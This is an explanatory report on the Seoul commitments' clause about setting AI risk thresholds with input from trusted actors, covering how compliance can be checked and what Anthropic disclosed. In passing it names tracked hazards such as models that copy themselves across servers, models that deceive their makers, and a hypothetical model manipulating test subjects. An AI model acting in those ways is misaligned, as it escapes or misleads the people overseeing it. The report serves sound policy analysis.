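# The Seoul promise to set AI risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, and how developers carried it out

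## What was agreed in Seoul and who signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are eight voluntary promises that developers of advanced AI models made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at the summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer says which severe risks it tracks, at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and what it will do when a model reaches that point. Under one clause, developers should set those points with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate.

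South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first meeting of the series at Bletchley Park in England. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a virtual session for world leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The UK government published the list of companies on the first day, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Signatories without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments separately pledged in Seoul to work out shared risk thresholds.

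### The signatories by home country

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
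| France | Mistral AI | none |

The four newcomers appeared on the British government's list on 7 February 2025, according to a report that day by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The Paris summit, the deadline for publishing a framework, opened three days later. Magic, a Californian company that builds coding models, already had a policy by then.

The commitments define a home government as the government of the country where an organisation has its headquarters. The United Kingdom co-wrote the announcement, but by this definition it is not the home government of any signatory. Google comes closest to being an exception, because the British press release lists it as "Google / Google DeepMind" and Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the company's framework, is based in London. The parent company, however, is American. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that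 tests advanced models, is an obvious place for developers to seek advice, but a signatory that does so is consulting another kind of trusted actor, not its home government.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the summit's closing press release, lists five of the six home governments in the table as signatories of the ministers' statement on severe risks. The exception is China, which sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign. At the same summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai made a promise about consulting governments. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise when they joined the following February.

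### The eight commitments

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the eight commitments fall under three headings. Numbers I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. In brief, signatories promise to:

- I: assess the risks of their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where appropriate;
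- II: set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless mitigated, with input from trusted actors, and check whether models have crossed them;
- III: explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds;
- IV: say in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or releasing it at all;
- V: keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and both draw on and contribute to emerging best practice;
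- VI: hold themselves to I to V through internal governance, with named roles and enough resources;
- VII: tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would raise risks or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit, and share the withheld detail with trusted actors as appropriate;
- VIII: explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

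Those last two commitments matter most to anyone checking from outside. Trusted actors usually give input in private, in meetings or in comments on a draft, so the public learns of it only if somebody reports it. Commitment VIII requires signatories to report on outside involvement, but a signatory can comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the two governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore argue that the commitments cover none of its models. However, the promise to publish a framework had a deadline and did not exempt such companies. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they announce the change publicly and give their reasons.

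The commitments are voluntary, and the two governments named no body to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking them. Several people who welcomed the commitments when they were announced treated them as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the British press release that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the pledge. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. A year later, Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, noted that some experts were still uneasy about relying on voluntary promises, and that speakers at the Paris summit had focused more on AI's benefits than its risks.

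The Seoul promise remains voluntary, but the law now requires the largest American signatories to publish a framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds. METR is an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models and tracks developers' frameworks.

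### How a safety framework works

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's process. The company first works out how a model could cause severe harm in a given domain and identifies the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in that harm. It then tests its models often enough to get a warning before one reaches that level. After a warning, it applies safeguards, mainly security against theft of the model and limits on what users can do with it.

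OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how these parts work in practice. The hazard, or category of severe harm, was cyberattacks, and the threshold was the level OpenAI calls "Critical". Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

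In testing, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that those problems might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and chained them into working attacks, one of which broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to cross the threshold.

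In response to that finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the general release on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that these protections also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

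A threshold set too high can bring in safeguards after the danger has arrived, while one set too low costs defenders a useful tool for little gain in safety. Developers can differ on where to set it even when they are considering the same hazard. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Google DeepMind's lowest cyber threshold in 2024 concerned a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, while OpenAI's "High" level, one step below "Critical", required attacks on hardened targets. The two levels triggered different safeguards, so they don't provide a simple ranking of the companies, but they do show that two well-informed developers made different judgements. The trusted-actors clause opens such judgements to outside input.

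Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, by METR's count, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds of the kind described here. The most common hazards were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Some developers also tracked large-scale manipulation, models that copy themselves across servers and keep themselves running, or models that deceive their makers.

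### Three frameworks older than the promise

Three signatories already had safety frameworks. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. The Seoul commitments were modelled on these documents, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation.

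These three companies already had thresholds when they promised to set them with input from trusted actors. Any outside input had to come either before the promise, while a company was writing its first version, or afterwards, in a revision. There is some evidence of input before the promise. Eight months before Seoul, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, for expertise it called "instrumental" in designing its evaluation procedures, and credited the group with originating the broader idea of responsible scaling. METR, whose surveys are among the best records of what developers published, had therefore advised one of those developers.

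Later consultation has to be checked version by version, because a company that consulted nobody in 2023 may have consulted widely since, or the reverse. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI presented its December 2023 framework as its answer on severe risks and promised a revision, with refined thresholds, later in the year (*An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its framework in September 2025 and added version 3.1 in April 2026.

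### What there is to find out

Readers can judge whether a signatory kept this part of the promise by checking whether it reported any outside input on its thresholds, who gave the input, and what changed as a result.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because developers tend to describe very different kinds of help in the same favorable terms. An outsider might persuade a developer to add a hazard to the list it tracks. Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and by version 3.0 it also covered harmful manipulation. That addition would be an example if an outsider prompted it.

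Calibrating a threshold is a smaller change, which keeps the same hazard but alters how capable a model must be to reach the threshold. OpenAI lowered its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in this way. In the 2023 framework, one way for a model to reach it was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". By 2026 it was enough to do this in many hardened critical systems, which a model could manage without meeting the 2023 description. This change, too, counts as a result of outside input only if somebody outside OpenAI argued for it.

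In 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), evaluated two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, and OpenAI cited this work in its update before the Paris summit. Such tests can show that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, but they do not change the threshold it is tested against. They fall under commitment I, which asks developers to take account of outside evaluations. The trusted-actors clause is in commitment II and concerns who helped to set the thresholds.

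## What the clause asks and how to check it

Under commitment II, signatories "will" set thresholds, which is a firm promise. The trusted-actors clause is softer, and almost every phrase leaves signatories some discretion. In the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, thresholds "should be defined" with outside input. The thresholds should also align with international agreements, and signatories should explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable risk.

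### The wording, phrase by phrase

The clause says that thresholds "should" be set with input from trusted actors, so a signatory that sets them alone has failed to do something it agreed it should do. This is a milder charge than breaking a promise, which a signatory does if it publishes no thresholds. The UK government blurred the difference on the day of the announcement by stating in its press release that companies "will take input from trusted actors". But the companies agreed to the commitments, not the press release, so the milder charge is the fair one.

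The clause does not define "input". A developer has taken input whether it spends a year working out a threshold with a government laboratory or gets an hour of comments on a draft, even if it rejects the advice. Seven months before Seoul, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what developers' safety policies might contain, used a stronger word. It suggested setting thresholds "in consultation with relevant external stakeholders", including government authorities. But even "input" implies that advice reaches the developer while it is setting or revising a threshold. Criticism of a published framework therefore becomes input only if the developer considers it for the next version.

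Between the guide and the summit, "stakeholders" also became "trusted actors". The guide's reason for involving stakeholders was that thresholds affect how much a developer harms or benefits society, and that some groups may suffer more than others. By that reasoning, anyone who stood to be harmed had a claim to be heard. The commitments make trust the qualification instead, but do not specify whose trust counts, so the developer decides. It could pick a university laboratory, a non-profit evaluator, a consultancy, a foreign government's institute or an industry body.

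The words "as appropriate" apply to home governments. On the natural reading, a developer should consult somebody, and should include its own government when that makes sense. The commitments don't say how to decide when it does. A developer has an obvious reason to consult others instead if its government has no office with relevant expertise, but a weaker excuse if its government runs an institute for testing advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found similar phrases throughout developers' own frameworks, even attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. They concluded that this wording preserves flexibility but may limit outside accountability.

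The phrase about international agreements has had little to apply to. Governments pledged in Seoul to work out shared thresholds, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a single authoritative and universally accepted set. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons but don't specify how much help from a model is too much. So a signatory can hardly violate this part of the clause, and gets little credit for meeting it.

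Signatories should also explain how they decided on their thresholds, though the commitments let them choose the length and detail. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe steps that a full explanation could follow. A developer first decides what likelihood and severity of harm would be too much. It then traces how a model could lead to that harm, and finally works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to pass the limit. Outsiders could contribute at each step, and an explanation that followed these steps would show where they had. In practice, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that developers had produced their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. When an explanation gives little detail, a reader can't tell whether the developer consulted nobody or consulted someone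 without saying so.

The examples of intolerable risk are the easiest part to check, because checking them requires no knowledge of what happened in private. A description of a model guiding an untrained person through the production of a dangerous virus counts as an example, but a reference to "catastrophic misuse" alone does not. Developers may choose the examples without outside help.

### Three commitments that look similar

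Outsiders also appear in commitments I, VII and VIII. A developer can keep all three without taking any advice on its thresholds.

| Commitment | What passes between developer and outsider | An example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Test results go to the developer, which considers them when it assesses risk | A government institute measures a model before release |
| II | Advice on thresholds goes to the developer | A biosecurity group argues for a lower threshold |
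| VII | Details too sensitive to publish go to the outsider | A developer briefs its home government on a coming training run |
| VIII | An account of outsiders' involvement goes to the public | A framework has a paragraph on external review |

Commitment VII is the easiest to mistake for commitment II, because both use the words "trusted actors" and mention home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer might share before it trains a model, including the start and end dates, the computing power, a description of the data, security measures, and whether the developer expects the model to approach a threshold. A government could receive all of this information without having any say in where the threshold was set. A well-informed government can give better advice, and a briefing can turn into a consultation,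 but a checker needs evidence that the consultation took place.

A developer's statement under commitment VIII is often the best place to find evidence about commitment II, because a reviewer who judges a draft framework may well comment on its thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, which invited papers for a conference in November 2024, separates the two subjects. It lists the question "Who should set thresholds and why?" under commitment II and outsiders' opportunities to contribute to frameworks under VIII. A developer that reports consulting nobody keeps commitment VIII but also admits that it fell short on II.

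### Nothing on which hazards to track

None of the eight commitments calls for outside advice on which hazards a developer should track. Under Commitment V, signatories promise to take account of the science of identifying AI risks, but they can do that by reading published research. In the preamble, they also endorse external red-teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, "for severe and novel threats". Such testing could uncover a new hazard, but finding one does not oblige the developer to add it to its framework.

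Risk managers in other fields treat searching for risks and setting criteria for how much risk is acceptable as separate tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in making this distinction. Organisations can also ask experts and affected people for help with the search. Under commitment II, however, a developer could satisfy the trusted-actors clause by taking advice on its biology and cyber thresholds, even if it ignored every warning about large-scale manipulation.

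Choosing hazards and setting thresholds are separate tasks, but they overlap when a developer sets its first threshold for a hazard. An outsider who persuades a developer to set its first threshold for nuclear weapons, for example, has also added nuclear weapons to the developer's list of hazards. That input counts under the clause, even though signatories never promised to seek advice on hazards.

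### A checking procedure

The following steps apply to any signatory.

1. **Find the passage.** Start with the current framework: its explanation of the thresholds, its list of changes and its acknowledgements. Then read the earlier versions, the announcements that accompanied them and the reports on individual models. Look for the outside party's own account as well, since the developer did not write it.
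2. **Identify the party.** Record its name, whether it is the developer's home government, and whether the developer pays it. "External experts" is not a name.
3. **Identify its role.** A party may have added a hazard, calibrated a threshold, tested a model against a threshold, reviewed the developer's compliance with its framework, or only received information. If it did several of these things, find separate evidence for each.
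4. **Look for a change that followed.** Compare the version before the input with the version after it. Note any new hazard, any threshold that moved, and any reason the developer gave.
5. **Grade the evidence.** Give "unnamed thanks" if the developer credits outsiders without identifying them, "named party" if it or the party reveals who gave the input, and "documented effect" if a source also connects that party's input to a particular change.

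Work counts towards the trusted-actors clause only if it adds a hazard, with a threshold for it, or calibrates a threshold. A developer can earn credit for testing under commitment I, for a briefing under VII and for a compliance review under VIII.

The grade measures how much an outsider can verify, not how much the advice mattered. An adviser who studies a threshold and agrees with it has given input, but no later version will show a change. Such advice may rate no higher than "named party", which is still enough to show that the developer did what the clause asks. A developer that describes a change in detail but credits it to anonymous experts rates only "unnamed thanks", because nobody can ask the experts whether the description is right.

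Timing alone doesn't justify the top grade. If a developer meets a government institute in March and lowers a threshold in June, the meeting may have had nothing to do with the change. A framework that doesn't mention consultation should be recorded as "not reported", since consultation may still have taken place. The omission is itself a shortcoming, because signatories should explain how they decided on their thresholds.

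### An invented example

Suppose a developer tracks one hazard, biological weapons. It gives 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and gives another 100 the same task with help from its model. If the model doubles the success rate, the developer must block most questions on the subject and tighten its security before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "if-then commitment". Without the model, 20 novices succeed, so the threshold is 40 successes in the group that has the model's help.

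A university biosecurity group persuades the developer to lower the threshold from 2 times the unaided rate to 1.5 times, or 30 successes. The next version of the framework names the group and gives its argument. A testing company, also named, then runs the experiment on a new model, and 34 novices succeed, 1.7 times the unaided rate. Finally, the developer adds a separate threshold for nuclear weapons to the framework and thanks "government experts" for proposing it.

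| Outsider | Role | Grade | Counts under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Calibrating a threshold | Documented effect | Yes |
| Testing company | Testing against a threshold | Named party | No; commitment I |
| "Government experts" | Adding a hazard | Unnamed thanks | Yes, on weak evidence |

With 34 successes, the developer must now apply the extra safeguards before releasing the model, which the old threshold would not have required. The testing company would have reported 1.7 in either case, so the university group's advice changed what the developer must do. The nuclear threshold does not affect the decision until somebody tests the model on nuclear tasks.

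A developer can also calibrate a threshold without changing the headline figure. With groups of 100, the 95% confidence interval around 1.7 runs from about 1.05 to 2.7, which includes both the old threshold and the new one. If an adviser had convinced the developer to apply safeguards whenever the upper end of that interval reached the threshold, the model would have triggered them even with the threshold at 2 times. The UK government made a related suggestion in its 2023 guide, that developers set lower "buffer" thresholds so that they act before a model reaches the dangerous level.

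An adviser might instead object to using a ratio. Multiplying the success rate by 1.7 adds 14 percentage points when 20% of novices succeed unaided, but only 1.4 points when 2% do. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because the same 5% rise would kill far more people if it applied to heart attacks than if it applied to shark attacks. A developer that took this advice would be recalibrating its threshold, even if the first model it tested fell on the same side as before.

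An actor's role can also change. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in discussions connected with the Paris summit valued studies with human subjects both for tracking known risks and for identifying new ones. If the testing company noticed the model manipulating the novices, and the developer responded by setting a threshold for manipulation, the company would have added a hazard during a test.

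### Why outside input could help

A developer does not have all the information it needs to choose a threshold. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack by multiplying three quantities:

*expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success*

Experiments like the one with the novices help to estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds, but not the number of attempts. If the result carried over to real attacks, the model in the example would raise that probability by 14 percentage points. That would mean one extra success about every seven years if there were one serious attempt a year, and more than one extra success a year if there were ten. The same test result could therefore justify quite different thresholds, depending on the number of attempts.

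Governments are better placed than developers to know how many attempts to expect. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about malicious actors' numbers, abilities and motives, and about society's weak points, while developers know what their models can do and how people use them. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion from a meeting of experts in government, industry, academia and civil society. They concluded that bodies such as AI security institutes should supplement developers' own tests with information about threats. This argument supports consulting somebody with access to that information, which would rule out a university department that knows no more about terrorist groups than the developer does.

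Developers also have a conflict of interest, because a strict threshold can delay their releases, while much of the harm from a lax one falls on other people. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to declare a finished model's risks acceptable after the fact. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it also creates an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. One of their remedies is to bring in more, and more varied, outside assessors, and to have each make estimates for only one stage of an attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it. This gives each assessor less opportunity to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer.

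A developer has its own reason for caution, since a disaster involving its model could ruin it, but this reason is weaker for harms that people can't trace to a particular company. Even a perfectly careful developer would also be deciding how much danger other people should accept. Caputo and colleagues call this an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to answer it. The trusted-actors clause goes only a short way in that direction, because the developer still decides after hearing the advice.

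### Why it may not be enough

The developer chooses whom to trust. It can invite people who share its view of the risks, leave out those who would press for a much stricter threshold, and still report "input from external experts" in its framework. The home government is a partial exception because the developer cannot choose its views, though the developer can decide that consulting it was not "appropriate". Naming the advisers would help, because readers could then judge their expertise and notice who was missing. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to go further and seek input from the public, for instance through panels that represent several groups.

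Some advisers may also be working for a fee, and an adviser who hopes for another contract has a reason to agree with the developer. But refusing all paid advice would be a mistake, because serious work on a biology threshold takes specialists' time. The methods that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest for assessing frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* show a trade-off between independence and access. Surveys of external researchers are highly independent, while auditors can see confidential information and question key staff, but only if somebody gives them access. A developer that uses paid advisers could disclose the payment and leave them free to disagree in public. Unless it does both, a paid adviser's approval is only weak evidence that the threshold is right, though it is still evidence that the developer took input.

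Secrecy is the most serious obstacle to checking from outside. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* pointed out that the exception in commitment VII limits what the public can learn. The best reason to consult a government is its classified knowledge, which is also a good reason for developers to say little about its advice. Stelling and colleagues add that a written commitment may not reflect what the company actually does, a caution that applies to everything a developer publishes.

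Yet the exception is narrower than a developer might like. Belfield recommends publishing part of the information on a sensitive subject and sharing the rest with trusted actors. On security, for example, a developer could say publicly that it considers its protections sufficient and give the details to the government. The same division would work for thresholds. In the invented example, the developer could publish the nuclear threshold and name the government office that proposed it, while keeping the intelligence behind it private.

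## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic and OpenAI have written more about outside input than the other signatories. By spring 2025 each could claim to have taken some, though there is little evidence of it. Anthropic listed what had guided its choice of dangerous capabilities, but removed the list from its policy in February 2026. OpenAI includes its home government among the bodies whose feedback it can consider when setting its thresholds, but its frameworks don't describe a case of this happening. Neither company's framework attributes a change in a threshold to advice from a named outsider.

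### Whom Anthropic listened to in 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025, seven weeks after the Paris summit. It set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the automation of AI research. Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments but did not go through them one by one, so anyone checking compliance has to find the relevant passages.

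In the next sentence, Anthropic thanked "the many external groups that provided invaluable guidance" on the policy. It did not name them, and the sentence doesn't show whether they argued for a lower biology threshold, for example, or only improved the wording of the security rules. Anthropic named METR in the same paragraph, but for introducing the general idea of a responsible scaling policy. It also gave an email address for suggestions, which shows that it was willing to hear advice but not that it had received any.

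After the thresholds, Anthropic explained how it had decided which capabilities to prioritise. It had used commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts, input from forecasters, public research, conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and its own internal discussions. This passage is more informative than the thanks because it connects outside advice to a particular decision. It also describes consultation that had already taken place.

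However, the decision was about which capabilities to prioritise, while the trusted-actors clause is about where to set thresholds. A model reached Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. An expert could have told Anthropic to prioritise biological weapons without having a view on whether that was the right threshold.

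Still, each capability in Anthropic's main table has at least one threshold, so advice to prioritise a capability was also advice to have a threshold for it. The passage is therefore relevant to the clause, but only as weak evidence.

The Forum is the only adviser that Anthropic named. According to OpenAI's report to the Paris summit, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the Forum with Google and Microsoft in July 2023, and Meta and Amazon joined later. Consulting it therefore means consulting competitors, who know a great deal about what advanced models can do but share Anthropic's interest in thresholds that don't delay releases. The commissioned reports raise a different concern, because Anthropic was the client and did not say who wrote them.

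Anthropic came closer to what the clause requires on cyberattacks. It had no threshold for them and put them on a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation. It planned to engage "experts in cyber operations" while it worked out a threshold for a later version. Advice at that stage would have counted as input on a threshold. But the 2026 versions contain no separate cyber threshold and don't report what any such experts recommended. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it was consulting experts about highly persuasive models, which it left out of the policy because it did not yet understand them well enough.

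### Advice on tests, and information for governments

Anthropic promised that it "will solicit input from external experts" when developing and carrying out its assessments of models and safeguards, and said it "may" also do so before making final decisions. This input belongs under commitment I, because Anthropic uses assessments to check whether a model has reached a threshold that has already been set.

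The distinction is less clear when the threshold is vague. Anthropic's weapons threshold depended on the word "significantly", and since October 2024 the company had not tied its thresholds to tests chosen in advance. An outside biologist who designed the test and said what result should cause alarm would have helped decide what "significantly" meant in practice, which amounts to calibrating the threshold. Anthropic did not report any such advice, so the promise counts only as outside help with testing.

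Two other passages concern sharing information outside the company. In one, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its baseline safeguards. Such a notice is a briefing under commitment VII. The home government would learn that Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold, but the government would have had no part in setting that threshold.

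The other passage is a footnote to the weapons threshold, in which Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It therefore kept a list of weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to apply stronger safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive, but planned to share it with organisations such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

Outside advice would have been especially useful here, because the list largely determined what the threshold meant in practice, and government institutes can draw on knowledge of weapons programmes that a company lacks. If an institute had replied that an item was missing or harmless, that would have counted as input, but the policy describes what Anthropic would send without mentioning any reply.

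In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also split its threshold for automating AI research into one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic explains these changes in the policy's change log without saying whether anyone outside the company was involved. It thanked outsiders elsewhere but didn't specify what they had changed.

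### What disappeared in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It left out the reference to the Seoul commitments, the thanks to external groups, and the account of how Anthropic had chosen its capabilities. It also dropped the promises to notify the US government and to share the sensitive list. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, did not restore any of these passages.

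Anthropic may still consult the same people. It also said it would cover some legal requirements in separate documents, so a duty to notify a government could appear in one of those. But signatories agreed that they should explain how they decided on their thresholds, and version 3.4 includes less about this than version 2.1 did.

The rewrite also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to apply the required safeguards or restrict the model. For each threshold, the new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

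Anthropic argues in the same document for giving outsiders more power than the Seoul commitments do. It thinks the best way to apply its recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. One reason is that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". This is also a good argument for outside input on thresholds, but the policy gives third parties no role in setting them.

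### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Outsiders' main role in version 3 is to comment on Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Its own experts write the draft, and Anthropic says it will usually seek feedback from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise", a phrase close to the one in the Seoul commitments. But these parties comment on Anthropic's assessment of its models, which falls under commitment I.

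A formal external review is more demanding. Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to its board, removing only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether Anthropic was right to remove what it did from the public version. They also state any disagreement with the main claims and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

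Anthropic's independence rules bar a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company. The people who do the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose success depends "entirely" on continued work with it and similar companies. An evaluator that earned most of its income from AI developers could still qualify under that wording.

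The review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has withheld so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

Anthropic would not have to commission a review of a heavily redacted report on a model that could help to create a new biological weapon, as long as the model had not crossed the threshold for automating research. It would not need a review for a highly capable model either, if it published the report in full. The second exemption is reasonable because anyone could examine the full report. The first is harder to defend, because companies have good reasons to withhold details about biology, so this is where readers most need somebody to check the report.

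Anthropic has partly closed this gap. According to the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2, effective on 29 April, allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board, to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. The report does not have to meet the two conditions, though the review may be private. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, whereas under version 3.0 the company only had to consult it.

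### Who can change Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic revised its thresholds three times between April and July 2026, and in one of those revisions it credited people who had commented. "Readers" had noted that version 3.0's threshold for automating AI research was unclear. A model would meet it by compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean that AI capabilities as a whole would advance twice as fast, or that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

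The two readings set quite different thresholds. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year:

*one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times*

*two normal years of progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81 times*

Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses the threshold when it produces something like the 81-fold gain. Researchers who worked twice as fast might not achieve that, because they could still have to wait for computing power, and doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the results. An earlier model could therefore have crossed a threshold based on productivity.

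This is the closest Anthropic came to documenting the effect of outside input. It identified a comment, the threshold the comment concerned, and the edit that followed. But it did not name the readers or say whether they worked outside the company, so the evidence rates only "unnamed thanks". The edit may also have been small, because Anthropic said it did not significantly change the substance of the policy, although the policy's change log lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

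In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at a model that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new threshold is stricter about harm, since it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, which is a higher bar than significant help. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern" and did not credit anyone.

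In July Anthropic again revised its threshold for automating research, because of issues that had "come up in discussion", but it did not say who took part. The main question was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady or even slowed it. Anthropic decided that it would not. The decision also affects outsiders' access, because the same threshold determines when an external review becomes mandatory.

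Formally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore has a say on thresholds, and Anthropic called it "an external body" in version 2.1 of the policy. The Seoul commitments do not define a trusted actor, so Anthropic could argue that consulting the trust fulfils the promise.

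That argument is weak, because a body that chooses most of the directors is part of the company's own governance, which commitment VI covers. Anthropic also does not report what the trust advised on any threshold. Outside reviewers have no formal role in changing the policy, but they could say in a published review that a threshold is too high. If Anthropic took that criticism into account in the next version, it would count as the kind of input the clause describes. The policy also requires a third party to review each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but this review does not cover whether the thresholds are right.

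### What OpenAI told the Paris summit

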